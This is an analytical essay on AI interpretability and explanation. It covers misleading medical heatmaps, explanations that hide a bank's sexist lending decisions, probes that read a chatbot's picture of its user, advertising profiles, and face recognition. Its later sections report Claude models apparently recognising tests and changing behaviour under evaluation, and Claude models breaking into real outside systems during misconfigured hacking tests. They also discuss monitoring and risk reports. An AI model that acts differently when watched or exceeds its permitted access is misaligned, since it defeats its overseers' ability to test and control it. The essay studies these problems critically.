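Asking users which explanations they prefer can make the problem worse. Jin, Zheng and Hamarneh describe how two of them learned this. They had been scoring explanations for plausibility, meaning how closely an explanation matches what a person would expect, because other researchers did. In one review, plausibility was the most common criterion, used in 62 of 181 papers. Then a surgeon told them he was satisfied with an explanation and could trust the prediction, and they noticed that the prediction was wrong. A developer who selects for plausibility will get convincing explanations for the model's mistakes as well as for its correct answers. Jin, Zheng and Hamarneh compare selecting this way to rewarding auditors for favourable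 reports.

*Some Critical and Ethical Perspectives on the Empirical Turn of AI Interpretability* (John-Mathews, 2021) showed how a company could end up hiding discrimination in a similar way. In its experiment, 800 people imagined that a bank's algorithm had refused them a loan. Half faced a sexist algorithm and were given the details of a woman in a German credit dataset whom it would have accepted if she had been a man. Each participant received either no explanation or one of three kinds: a points table, a feature attribution, or a counterfactual explanation of how a different loan amount or repayment period would have changed the result.

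| Explanation | Criticised the sexist decision | Criticised the decision that ignored sex |
|---|---|---|
| Points table | 51% | 35% |
| Feature attribution | 55% | 44% |
| Counterfactual | 38% | 39% |

Without any explanation, 55% of participants criticised the sexist decision. Only the counterfactual explanation reduced criticism significantly. It left out sex because applicants can't change it, and people who received it were no more critical of the sexist algorithm than of the other one. This was despite its strange advice that the bank would have accepted them if they had asked for between €3,000 and €4,000 instead of €1,500. A bank that tried every explanation on its customers and kept the one that drew the fewest complaints would choose the counterfactual, even if nobody at the bank intended to hide anything.

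John-Mathews did not observe a bank doing this, and people may react differently to a real refusal. The experiment also tested the points table poorly, because the total printed in the sexist version leaves out the points for sex. But the experiment shows that the same information can reveal a fault to some readers and not to others. Among participants with higher education who saw the points table or the attribution, 78% wanted to contest the sexist decision and 47% the other one. Among those without higher education, the figures were 36% and 32%.

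John-Mathews suggests two remedies. Regulators could define interpretability and have experts examine algorithms without relying on customers' reactions. Or designers could plant a fault in a model and check whether an explanation reveals it to many different kinds of people. Jabbour and colleagues in effect ran this second test on heatmaps and found that they did not reveal the faults.

### Showing what colleagues did

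Researchers in human-centred explainable AI, who start with the people using a system, have responded by explaining more than just the model. In 2021 Ehsan and colleagues proposed "social transparency", which they developed through a scenario about sales staff. *Explainable AI Reloaded* (2024) describes it as attaching a note to an AI system's output about who did what with it, when and why.

In a hospital, a model might grade a tumour as a glioblastoma, and a note might show that in March a senior surgeon rejected the same advice for a similar patient. She rejected it because the patient had recently had radiotherapy, which can make a scan look worse, and a biopsy proved her right. The surgeon reading the note then has a specific reason that no heatmap supplied to doubt the model's answer for patients like this one. In the earlier notation, such notes could lower *v* without lowering *u*.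 They require no change to the model and would work even if nobody could see inside it.

A scenario can show how such notes might help, but testing whether they make people more accurate would take an experiment like Jabbour's, preferably one in which some of the colleagues' notes were wrong. If earlier doctors had followed a biased model too readily, the notes would show many doctors agreeing with it, and the next doctor would have even more reason to agree. A hospital could also use the notes to monitor its staff, and doctors who expected this might write down reasons that seemed safe instead of their real ones.

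Social transparency doesn't replace research on the model either. If notes showed that surgeons kept overriding a model for elderly patients, the hospital would know something was wrong, but an engineer would probably still have to examine the model to discover that it was basing its predictions on the patients' bones.

### Whether power decides whom explanations serve

Jin, Zheng and Hamarneh think that better designs alone will not solve the problem, because its root cause is an imbalance of power. They support this with four cases from explainable AI, which are that researchers

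- are vague about whom explanations are for, and tend to make them for other technical people
- design them on simple tasks, such as labelling photographs, and neglect harder ones, such as reading brain scans
- judge them by plausibility, which builds trust in wrong predictions
- treat explanation as something that costs accuracy, so that accuracy wins

They argue that in each case the usual practice suits the technical side at the expense of users, though they don't accuse individual researchers of bad faith. They think power works through "paths of least resistance", since researchers who follow the field's conventions find it easier to publish, win funding and advance. Two of them used plausibility for this reason when they were new to the field.

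The cases are a good argument that doctors' needs come second. A review by Ud Din and colleagues, who are outside the group, provides some support. They excluded 90 papers at the final stage because no health professional had evaluated the explanations, and only 12 of the 51 studies they kept had appeared in journals mainly for practising clinicians.

The argument that power is the cause is much weaker, because a practice can benefit one side without being caused by that side's power. The difficulty of recruiting doctors could explain a lot. Jin, Fatehi and colleagues contacted 236 eligible physicians to recruit 35, while photographs of bees are easy to download. Doctors' own preferences could also explain some of it. Doctors report that explanations are useful and increase their trust, and the surgeon who trusted a wrong prediction liked its explanation. Even if researchers gave doctors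 everything they asked for, they might still produce plausible but misleading heatmaps.

The method also makes it easy for the researchers to find what they were looking for. Jin, Zheng and Hamarneh wrote the case descriptions, and one of them then coded them for themes. They acknowledge that their own research experience limits their evidence and that others should check their diagnosis. They define power as the capacity to have an effect despite opposition, but the opposition in their cases is a set of ethical principles. None of the cases describes a doctor or patient who asked for a different explanation and was refused. COMPAS is better evidence of power, because Loomis asked for the formula and the vendor kept it secret.

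They could answer that people rarely ask for what they have never been offered, and they quote the remark that "power works most effectively when it is disguised". That may be true, but it makes the diagnosis hard to test. One test would be to compare research that hospitals or patient groups fund and direct with research that developers control. If the hospital and patient-group projects produced explanations that helped doctors catch more wrong predictions, the diagnosis would look much stronger. If they produced the same heatmaps, cost and habit would be more likely causes.

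Some of their advice is worth taking either way. They want researchers to ask whom each design choice serves and whom it could put at risk, and they want the field to give as much attention to a method's limitations as to its performance. But their most specific proposal is technical. They report a proof that a doctor and a model together can outperform either alone, whichever is more accurate, if explanations reliably indicate when a prediction is uncertain or likely to be wrong. Developers could aim for such explanations without any change in who holds power. Jin, Zheng and Hamarneh would probably reply that two of them arrived at this goal only by watching surgeons misuse heatmaps, and that the field's conventions had given them little reason to watch.

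## Reading a chatbot's picture of its user

A chatbot may change its advice based on the user's apparent age, sex or income. Asking the chatbot whether it does this is little help, because language models often give convincing but false accounts of how they reached an answer. In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) instead read estimates of these traits from the model's internal state. They built a dashboard that shows users the estimates and lets them change them. A company could use the same method to profile its users without telling them.

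### How a probe works

A language model produces long lists of numbers, called activations, as it processes text. A probe is a simple classifier that looks for a pattern in them. Chen and colleagues used LLaMa2Chat-13B, an open model from Meta that produces 5,120 activations at each layer for each piece of text. The probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds the results to get a total *s*, and converts *s* into a probability with Smart Check's formula, 1 / (1 + e^(−*s*)).

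A probe learns its weights from conversations labelled with the user's traits. Chen and colleagues couldn't find suitable human conversations, so they had language models invent them, for example by asking for a conversation with a male user. The resulting 13,900 conversations covered age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. After each one, they added the words "I think the age of this user is" (or the gender, and so on) and recorded the activations at the last word. The probe for "older adult" was trained to distinguish older adults from everyone else. They held back a fifth of the conversations for testing.

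A probe can find information that the model never uses, so the researchers also tested whether the pattern affected the answers. They trained a second set of probes and used those probes' weights to push the activations towards one trait or its opposite while the model was answering. For each trait they asked 30 questions, such as how to style one's hair for a formal event. They then asked GPT-4, a more capable model, to match each answer to its setting.

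| | Age | Gender | Education | Socioeconomic status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe correct on held-back conversations | 98% | 94% | 96% | 97% |
| GPT-4 correct about which answer went with which setting | 100% | 93% | 100% | 97% |

When asked about transport to Hawaii, the chatbot at first suggested both direct and connecting flights. After the researchers set the user's socioeconomic status to low, it replied that there were no direct flights. The model "assumes" someone is poor only in the sense that its activations contain a pattern associated with low socioeconomic status and that this pattern changes its answers.

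The accuracy figures in the first row are probably too optimistic. Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025) point out in *Reading Between the Prompts* that the invented users revealed their traits mostly through the stereotypes of the model that wrote them. A probe trained on such conversations may partly be detecting stereotypes.

### What people did with the dashboard

Nineteen people tried the dashboard while asking for advice on an outfit, a trip and an exercise plan. After six turns of conversation, its readings of their age, gender and education were right 78% of the time on average. This is weak evidence that the probes can tell real users apart, even though they had no information about the group's makeup. All 19 users were adults with at least a college degree, and 11 were women, so a dashboard that always displayed "adult, college-educated, female" would have scored about 86%,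 assuming nobody was over 64.

The readings were also less accurate for women (58.6%) than for men (70.4%), averaged over all turns. A wrong reading could still be informative. One man kept getting suggestions for dresses, and the dashboard showed that the model had classified him as a woman.

Nearly half of the participants used the controls to find biased answers. When one of them set his status to low, the chatbot cut his ten-day trip to the Maldives to eight days. Three got more detailed answers when they set their gender to male. One woman said it made her sad that the settings for a better answer "didn't actually match my profile".

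Five participants were uncomfortable seeing the readings, and seven worried about privacy, including three who feared companies would use the information to target advertisements. But participants generally wanted the dashboard. One said that if the model was always making these assumptions, "I'd rather see it and be able to adjust it". Most of them had a background in science or technology, so other people may be less keen.

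### Later studies of what models assume

A chatbot can infer a user's gender from stereotypes even when the user has stated a different one. Neplenbroek and colleagues built 14,000 conversations from templates, to control exactly what each user revealed, and ran them on three open models. All three inferred users' traits from stereotypes about food, drinks, hobbies and character. In some conversations the user stated their gender at the start and then discussed hobbies associated with another gender, and all three models sometimes switched to that other gender. The researchers could largely correct this by using a probe's weights to shift the models' activations back towards the gender the user had stated.

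Yan, Wu and Le (2026), in *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, compared film recommendations in pairs of conversations that were the same except for hints about the user's race, gender or age. Hints that the user was Black or a child changed the recommendations in all five models they tested, while hints that the user was white made no significant difference in any. The more the hints changed a model's activations, the more its recommendations tended to change, with a correlation of up to 0.87. In some models, removing the part of the activations associated with a hint suppressed its effect, often better than asking the model to ignore demographics, which sometimes made the stereotyping worse.

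Newer methods can read many more traits. A probe detects only one trait, and each new trait needs its own labelled conversations. In *Predictive Concept Decoders*, Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025) instead trained a language model to answer questions in English about another model's activations. They trained it on 78 user traits, such as employment and marital status. It could also answer questions about gender and age, which they had left out of its training on user traits.

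Researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, can now turn activations into English descriptions without labelling any traits. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, report that these descriptions include users' gender or occupation when the context suggests it. The method helped them fix a fault in an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which answered an English message in Russian. The descriptions suggested that the model persistently represented the user as a native Russian speaker. The researchers then found the cause in the training data, where someone had translated prompts into English but left the answers in the original language.

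The descriptions also contain many false details, though their general themes are more reliable. An engineer can check a description against the training data, as these researchers did. A company that copied the descriptions into customer profiles would record false claims about real people.

Dashboards can also show the model's own traits, such as its tendency to flatter. Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration*, tested one in a randomised study of 246 people. Those who saw it were somewhat better at predicting and judging how a chatbot behaved, and less overconfident about their predictions. This kind of dashboard poses less risk to privacy because it doesn't display guesses about the user.

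### One reading, two uses

Suppose Dana asks a chatbot about flights to Hawaii and mentions that she shares a flat and uses coupons. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose that the model has only three activations, with values 2, 1 and −1, and that the probe for low socioeconomic status gives them weights of 0.8, 0.5 and −0.3. The total is

0.8 × 2 + 0.5 × 1 + (−0.3) × (−1) = 2.4,

which gives a probability of 92%. The chatbot tells her that there are no direct flights.

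If Dana has a dashboard, she sees the 92% and suspects it influenced the answer. She turns the setting down, and the software pushes the activations away from the "low status" pattern until the total is −1.6 and the probability is 17%. The chatbot answers again and this time lists the direct flights.

Even if Dana has no dashboard, the company that runs the chatbot can calculate the 92%. It could store the number with her account and use it to show her ads for high-interest loans. She wouldn't know why she was seeing the ads, and would still believe there were no direct flights.

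The probe is equally accurate in both cases, but mistakes matter less to the company than to Dana, who needs the reading to be right about her. Suppose that 200 of every 1,000 users are poor, and that the probe classifies 78% of poor users and 78% of the others correctly. It will label 156 poor users as poor, along with 176 who aren't. Only 47% of the people it labels poor are poor, but a lender choosing users at random would find that only 20% were, so it would gladly pay to reach the labelled group.

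Publishing such methods probably helps users more than it helps profilers, provided that somebody builds the dashboard. A company that runs a chatbot already has the text of every conversation and can ask a language model to guess the user's traits from it. *When Ads Become Profiles* (2025) found that ordinary language models can infer private attributes from just the advertisements a person is shown. Probes may make profiling cheaper for the company, but it can already profile users without them. Dana, on the other hand, has no other good way to find out what the model assumes about her.

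Some people object to the inference itself. The forum post *Language Models Model Us* argues that users might prefer models not to routinely infer their gender, ethnicity or beliefs, whether the model or somebody else exploits the information. A dashboard doesn't address this objection, but removing the pattern from the activations might.

### Advertising in chatbots in 2026

The participants who feared targeted advertisements were right to expect them. OpenAI announced a test in the United States in February (*Testing ads in ChatGPT*, 2026) and by August had expanded it to countries including the United Kingdom, Brazil and Japan. Users of the free plan and the low-cost Go plan may see advertisements, while subscribers to the more expensive plans don't.

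According to OpenAI's help page *Ads in ChatGPT*, the company chooses advertisements partly by the topic and intent of the current conversation. If personalisation is on, it can also use past chats, the chatbot's memory of the user and the user's reactions to earlier advertisements. OpenAI says advertisers never see conversations and receive only totals, such as the number of clicks. It also says advertisements don't influence the chatbot's answers and aren't placed near conversations about health or politics. Users can turn personalisation off, and those on the free plan can opt out of advertisements in return for fewer messages.

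Advertisers can still learn some things about individuals under these promises. OpenAI tells advertisers that they can add tracking codes to their links to identify visitors who come from ChatGPT. A lender whose advertisement appears beside conversations about debt can guess something about anyone who clicks on it, without seeing the chat. The Keyword, a news site, reports that OpenAI's US privacy policy of April 2026 also allows the company to receive purchase data from advertisers and to share device and cookie identifiers with marketing partners.

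Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, announced that from 16 December 2025 it would use people's interactions with its AI to personalise posts and advertisements, and said that more than a billion people used Meta AI every month (Meta, 2025). TechRadar's *Your chats with Meta AI will start affecting what ads you see* reported that users could not opt out, though Meta was excluding WhatsApp conversations for the time being.

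So companies do choose advertisements using what people tell chatbots, but this doesn't show that any of them uses probes to do it. OpenAI's help page doesn't mention activations, and says that advertisements run on systems separate from the chat model. Profiling can also protect users. OpenAI infers age, one of the traits on Chen's dashboard, to keep advertisements away from users under 18. It predicts who they are from signals such as their usage patterns and the topics they discuss.

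It is now fairly easy to run probes on live conversations. *Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026) presents free software that reads a model's activations while the model is serving users. Its main purpose is safety, such as stopping a reply when a probe detects toxic content, but it can also run probes in the background without slowing the reply, so a user would have no sign of them. The documentation discourages covert surveillance and guessing sensitive traits, and recommends that operators disclose what they monitor. This is good advice, but Khatri cannot make operators follow it.

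### What decides between the two uses

Reading a chatbot's picture of its user requires access to the model's activations. Chen and colleagues could build their dashboard because Meta had published the model, and anyone with a powerful enough computer could do the same with another open model. People who use ChatGPT through its website would see such readings only if OpenAI provided them.

A company's willingness to show users the model's guesses about them probably depends on how it earns its money. A company that sells subscriptions could market a dashboard as a feature. One that relies on advertising has more reason to keep the guesses private, but it might also welcome a dashboard because a user who corrects the model's guess about her income gives the company a more accurate profile. A trustworthy dashboard would therefore need a rule against using corrections for anything except correcting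 the model's picture of the user.

Under the European Union's GDPR, Dana can ask to see the 92% if a company stores it with her account, and she can refuse profiling for direct marketing. The law gives extra protection to data about ethnicity, health and political opinions, among others, but not to data about age, gender, education or wealth. She may also find it hard to ask about a reading that the company used briefly and then discarded. According to OpenAI's help page, personalised advertisements are not initially available in the European Economic Area or Switzerland. The page doesn't explain why, but data-protection law is a likely reason.

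Americans have no equivalent federal law, so campaigners have to look for other legal grounds. EPIC, an American privacy group, argues that Meta's use of chats for advertising falls under an existing order from the consumer protection regulator, the Federal Trade Commission, that requires Meta to assess the privacy risks of new practices. It argues that chats are much more sensitive than ordinary behavioural data because they may reveal people's relationships, mental health and political views.

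### Face recognition and the human reviewer

Dana objects that the model has misjudged her or that the company is keeping its judgement secret, and a dashboard could help with both problems. It would not help someone who objects to being identified at all. Froude's opinion article *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance* (2026) describes agents photographing protesters and observers without their permission. The agents use an app that the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which runs border and immigration enforcement, says can "determine or verify" a person's identity.

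Suppose the app correctly identifies a woman filming an arrest. An explanation might show that the match relied mainly on her eyes and jaw, but that wouldn't help her, because she objects to the government knowing who she is. Better interpretability could even harm her if engineers used it to make the app more accurate. The Danish welfare recipients whose health suffered under constant checks had a similar complaint.

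Government policy requires safeguards for some of these tools. A White House memorandum of April 2025 directs agencies to assess the effects of "high-impact" AI, train the staff who use it and let people appeal. AI counts as high-impact if its output is "a principal basis" for a decision that significantly affects someone's rights or safety. According to Froude, DHS has declined to classify its AI tools for immigration enforcement as high-impact, arguing that a human always reviews the output before acting.

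Froude replies that people can't review an output without being influenced by it. The experiment in which biased models misled hospital clinicians supports her. But influence alone doesn't make an output a principal basis for a decision. If it did, almost any tool's output would qualify.

Her main example is stronger. DHS uses towers along the border that scan for people, and it says the system "merely alerts" agents to things it was trained to detect. Agents can't watch the whole border themselves, so where they go depends largely on the alerts. An agent who checks the picture can dismiss a false alarm but can't review what the tower failed to flag.

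Human review is also weak when the reviewer looks at the same evidence the machine used. *AI Agnotology, Cognitive Surrender, and Policing Accountability* (Vagle, 2026) describes the case of Angela Lipps, whom police arrested in Tennessee in July 2025 for bank fraud in North Dakota. Local police had relied on a face-recognition program that searches billions of photographs. Lipps had never been to North Dakota and had proof that she was in Tennessee at the time of the fraud, but she spent more than five months in jail before a judge dismissed the charges.

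The program's maker said that its system requires "independent corroboration" by trained police. The department offered much the same defence, and the advice is sound if police follow it. Suppose a program compares a suspect with a billion faces and wrongly matches one in a million. It will find about 1,000 innocent people. An officer who compares the photographs will probably agree with the program, because it picked those people for their resemblance to the suspect. Evidence of where Lipps was on the day would have been independent of her face.

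Explaining the match might have shown that it was weak, but checking her whereabouts would have cleared her even if the match had looked perfect. A rule that police must find other evidence before an arrest would protect people in her position but not the woman filming the arrest, who needs a limit on when agents may use the app at all.

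## Interpretability inside the companies that sell language models

In 2023 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz told the US president, and later the British Parliament, that researchers had solved the black box problem. The firm wrote that people who want safety guidelines for AI often point to the opacity of models, but that "recent advancements in the AI sector have resolved this issue". If that had been true, governments would have had one less reason to regulate the companies the firm invests in.

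The claim was false. According to *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, an online supplement to a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, researchers at leading AI companies publicly rejected it. Neel Nanda, who runs Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, said that almost any machine learning researcher should have known better. Martin Casado, a partner at the firm, had made the same claim at a US Senate forum and later admitted that it was wrong. The programmer John Carmack, who had signed the statement without proofreading it, also admitted that it was wrong and added that he didn't care much about the issue. Yudkowsky and Soares campaign against building superhuman AI, so they have a reason to publicise the episode, but the admissions came from people on the other side of that debate. As far as they know, nobody has corrected the record with either government.

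The episode supports the critics of interpretability in one respect, since a claim about understanding models was politically useful before any research supported it. But some of those who denied the claim were researchers at companies that might have gained from lighter regulation. Such companies now study the internals of their own models and use the results in public safety assessments.

### A network as a natural object

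Most of these researchers believe that they can find out how a language model works, and that their findings will be true whoever owns the model. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, explains why language models are suited to this kind of study. He writes that they are "grown more than they are built", a phrase he takes from his colleague Chris Olah. Their mechanisms develop during training without anyone designing them, so researchers have to discover them.

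Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, mention a small network that learned to add numbers that wrap around, as hours do on a clock. On a 12-hour clock, 9 + 5 = 2. A person adds the numbers to get 14 and subtracts 12. The network used a different method, which researchers understood only in retrospect. In simplified form, it turned each number into an angle. On the clock, 9 is at 270° and 5 is at 150°. Together they make 420°, which is a full turn plus 60°, and 2 is at 60°. A network can combine two angles *a* and *b* by multiplying and adding their sines and cosines, because

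cos(*a* + *b*) = cos *a* × cos *b* − sin *a* × sin *b*.

Nobody programmed the network to use trigonometry, no company profits from its doing so, and anyone with a copy of the network can check that it does.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) defend this view in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*. They argue that trained networks contain implicit explanations that researchers can extract, so how faithfully an explanation fits a network is a well-defined question. They require a mechanistic explanation to describe causes inside the model and to be refutable by experiment. Zednik judged an explanation partly by whether it answers the question a particular person needs answered, but Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold that an explanation can satisfy everybody and still be false. They acknowledge that the field can succeed only if a conjecture they call "explanatory optimism"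 is true, roughly that people can understand what networks have learned.

Chatbots used to answer that 9.11 is bigger than 9.9. Yudkowsky and Soares describe how Transluce, an independent research lab, investigated this error in Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model. The lab's researchers had already recorded which kinds of text made each part of the network most active, and had trained another model to summarise the results in English. When they asked Llama which number was bigger, some of the most active parts were associated with dates, the September 11 attacks and Bible verses. As a date or a verse, 9.11 does come after 9.9. When the researchers suppressed those parts, Llama gave the right answer.

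Yudkowsky writes that he started applauding at the end of the demonstration, but he also notes that the same fault would have been trivial to fix in a five-line program. The engineers who built Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov, could explain exactly what every number in it meant, while Transluce knew only roughly what each part of Llama was associated with. Yudkowsky and Soares guess that interpretability needs to be 50 to 5,000 times more advanced than it is.

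### A risk inside the model

Most of the harms in the earlier cases depended on what an organisation wanted from its model or how it treated people. A benefits agency could stop watching people, and a vendor could publish its formula. Amodei worries about a different kind of harm, in which training produces a model that deceives its makers. Such a model might be dangerous even if its owners were honest and well-intentioned, because it would deceive them too.

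He argues that watching a model's behaviour is a poor way to detect deception, because a deceptive model would behave well when it thought somebody was checking. He compares it to asking someone whether they are a terrorist. You might learn something from how they answer, but you wouldn't rely on it. If researchers could read the model's internal state, they could look for the deception directly. This is probably the best reason to study models separately from their settings, since an institution could improve without its staff learning what the model was doing.

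Amodei's goal is a kind of MRI scan for AI that would very probably reveal a wide range of problems, such as deception, a tendency to seek power and weaknesses in a model's safeguards. In 2025 he was willing to bet on reaching it within five to ten years, and Anthropic aimed to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. The company had so far identified more than 30 million features, or patterns that correspond to concepts, in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model. Amodei thought that even a small model might contain a billion, in which case the company had found about 3% of Sonnet's features at most.

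### Looking for signs that a model knows it is being tested

By November 2026 Anthropic was using interpretability tools in the safety assessment of one of its newest models, Claude Mythos 5.2. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes and criticises the results. Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that someone is testing it. A model may mention in its answer or written reasoning that it is being tested, but it may also recognise a test without writing about it, in which case only its internal state could reveal that it had done so.

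Anthropic ran automated audits that put the model in many situations. An investigator with interpretability tools then examined each transcript, and a judge gave it a score from 1 to 10. A score of 1 meant the readings of the model's internals showed no sign that it treated the situation as a test. Scores from 2 to 5 meant the evidence was weak or the model's awareness of being tested was unconnected to anything it did. A score of 6 or more meant the readings linked that awareness to a concrete choice.

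Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more on 43% of its transcripts. For earlier models, the figure was 36% for Claude Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. Anthropic could hardly have got these numbers just by reading what the models wrote, so this is a real use for interpretability. Anthropic published the result even though it is bad news for the company.

cheema's complaint is that readers can't tell what the 43% means for safety. The wording makes it unclear how common test awareness was, and the company gives little or no estimate of how it changed the model's behaviour. Anthropic's published principles for Claude ask it to behave the same way whether or not it thinks someone is testing it. If it did so, awareness would do no harm. But the 43% counts transcripts in which awareness apparently influenced a substantive choice.

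The direction of the influence matters. For example, suppose a model misbehaves in 10 of 1,000 audit transcripts, and awareness affected its choices in 430 of the 1,000.

| How awareness affects the model | Where the 10 cases occur | Misbehaviour when awareness plays no part |
|---|---|---|
| It stops the model from misbehaving | All among the other 570 transcripts | 10 / 570 = 1.8% |
| It makes no difference to misbehaviour | Spread evenly | 10 / 1,000 = 1.0% |
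| It makes the model misbehave, because nothing seems to be at stake | All among the 430 transcripts | 0 / 570 = 0% |

An audit's reported rate of 1% could therefore be too low or too high. Even this range assumes that the situations were otherwise similar and that the tools detected every case of awareness. Researchers could narrow the range by suppressing the pattern associated with awareness and rerunning the same situations, as Chen and colleagues did with patterns for users' traits. They would then see whether the model behaved better or worse.

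The scores also depend on how good the tools are. Anthropic's method for turning activations into English produces many false details, so outsiders can't tell whether the 43% is accurate without knowing how often the investigator reports test awareness that isn't there.

### When a company blames the setting

Critics usually ask people to look at the setting because they think focusing on the model lets institutions avoid too much of the blame, but a company can also find it convenient to blame the setting.

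Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four occasions when Claude models broke into real computer systems belonging to other organisations. In each case, someone was testing the model's hacking skills and had told it that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the open internet. The setting contributed, since a properly isolated model could not have reached those systems.

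*Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays a criticism of the company's next step, which was to tell the US Congress that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" and not as evidence of misaligned goals. The company later retreated from this position, and Amodei accepted that it could have handled the matter better.

A configuration mistake explains how the models reached real systems, but not whether they noticed signs that the systems were real and carried on. Researchers could investigate this by reading the models' written reasoning and internal activity, and the answer would matter a great deal to anyone deciding whether to give these models network access. Studying the model on its own can therefore help hold its maker to account, because it prevents the maker from blaming everything on circumstances.

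### Money, community and purpose

Amodei writes openly that Anthropic will try to use interpretability to gain a unique commercial advantage, particularly in industries where customers will pay for explanations of decisions, and he tells competitors who dislike this to invest more in it themselves. He points out that lenders can't use models for some mortgage decisions because the law requires an explanation. A company could therefore make money by producing better explanations or, probably at lower cost, ones that merely satisfy a regulator.

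His policy proposals also serve his company's interests. He opposes requiring companies to scan their models, because the methods are too immature for lawmakers to know what to ask for. He would rather require companies to disclose how they use interpretability in testing. He wants export controls on chips to China, which would slow some of Anthropic's competitors. This overlap is worth noticing, but it doesn't make his arguments wrong, and the one about immature methods seems right.

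Commercial interest is more likely to bias which findings a company publishes than to make a particular finding false. A company could examine a model in twenty ways and publish only the five most reassuring results, all of them true. Replication, the usual scientific remedy for error, wouldn't correct this bias. Outsiders could confirm all five results and still have a misleading picture of the model because they wouldn't know about the other fifteen.

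Funding and community also influence the field. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) finds that researchers use the word "mechanistic" in four ways. The narrowest technical sense requires a claim about causes, while a broader one covers any study of a model's internals. The word also names a cultural movement that grew up separately from the older community of researchers who interpret language models. Finally, it can refer to the whole field of interpretability, and some of the older community have accepted the label. Saphra and Wiegreffe trace the confusion to the division between the two communities. People in one may therefore overlook or rediscover what people in the other already know, and a researcher's choice of problem will partly depend on which community trained her.

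Yudkowsky and Soares write that they once told a large philanthropic foundation to spend a billion dollars on interpretability if it could find a way. One reason was that funders could judge interpretability research more easily than other work on AI safety. Another was that people with conventional credentials could do it, so the foundation wouldn't have to deal with "giving money to weirdos". These reasons make sense for a grant-maker but have nothing to do with which questions about AI matter most. The foundation didn't spend the billion dollars. Yudkowsky and Soares guess that in early 2025 interpretability had about 0.1% as many people and 0.01% as much money as work on making AI more capable.

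This affects what researchers look for, though not whether the network trained on clock arithmetic uses trigonometry. Researchers worried about deception will build tools to detect it. The same tools could reveal that a chatbot gives worse advice to people it classifies as poor, but only if someone uses them to check for that.

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams et al., 2025) raises a difficulty that would exist even without commercial interests. To explain a network, researchers first have to divide it into parts, and there may be several good ways to do this, depending on what they want to explain. Sharkey and colleagues' review illustrates the problem. Single neurons are the obvious parts, but many respond to several unrelated things, and whole layers seem too coarse. Researchers therefore look for combinations of neurons that correspond to single concepts, but the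 theory behind these methods is still weak.

An engineer who wants to stop a model from insulting people may need to find only one broad pattern that strengthens before an insult, while one who wants to know why it makes mistakes in arithmetic may have to trace dozens of small steps. They would draw different diagrams of the same network. Both diagrams could be accurate, though either could be wrong. Purpose therefore helps determine which true things researchers report, which is a weaker form of dependence than critics sometimes suggest.

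Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network's decision-making as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour or achieve other practical goals. This is close to Krishnan's point that people want interpretability as a means to other ends. Critics and companies can still use prediction as a neutral test, because both can check whether a prediction about a model comes true.

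Their review has nearly thirty contributors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, universities and independent groups, so its concessions carry some weight. They write that the field's goals and methods "do not exist in a vacuum", and that social and technical problems both influence their work and result from it. The fourth section treats two such problems as unsolved: how to turn technical progress into something governments can use to regulate AI, and a set of social and philosophical questions about the field itself. So the researchers don't expect better science to produce better policy automatically. Technical problems still take up most of the review, which therefore concedes much less than the critics want, but its position is very different from the claim that Andreessen Horowitz made to two governments.

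### What outsiders are in a position to believe

Almost nobody who reads a company's findings about a large commercial model can repeat the work, because the company doesn't publish the model. Readers have to decide whether to trust the company or whoever checked its evidence.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, bases its argument for safety on the setting as well as the model. Its section on misalignment, meaning a model's pursuit of aims its makers did not intend, makes eight claims. Several are about the models, such as the claim that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely. Others are about the company, including that staff and software would probably catch or contain many kinds of harm through monitoring, restricted computing environments and code reviews. The report also includes Claude's review of the assessment, but this is not a substitute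 for an outside opinion.

Some of the changes in the report had little to do with the models' inner workings. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company raised its rating of the misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". It also changed its assessment of chemical and biological risk for an earlier period after finding that one of its safety filters had an unnoticed gap for eleven months. The filter was outside the model, so even a perfect scan of the model would not have found the gap.

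METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities and behaviour, reviewed the section on misalignment in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less credit to the company's safeguards and training. They described the report as far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment, and weren't confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there was one.

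Jurkovic and colleagues based part of their assessment on the internal version of the report, which contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one. Those examples made them think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The monitoring was equally effective whichever version someone read. But a member of the public who read carefully and reasoned well would still have had too much confidence in it, because the company had withheld the examples. So a finding's truth can be independent of the institution that produced it even when people's reasons for believing it depend on that institution. The company may have had a good reason to withhold the examples, such as security, but doing so made its safeguards look better, and readers could not correct for that until METR told them.

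Anthropic had the right to redact METR's review or veto its publication, but did neither. METR reports that it made small changes to wording and method while Anthropic was reviewing the text, but changed none of its conclusions. This is somewhat reassuring, though less than it would be without the veto, because readers would not have seen a review that Anthropic had blocked.

### More access for reviewers

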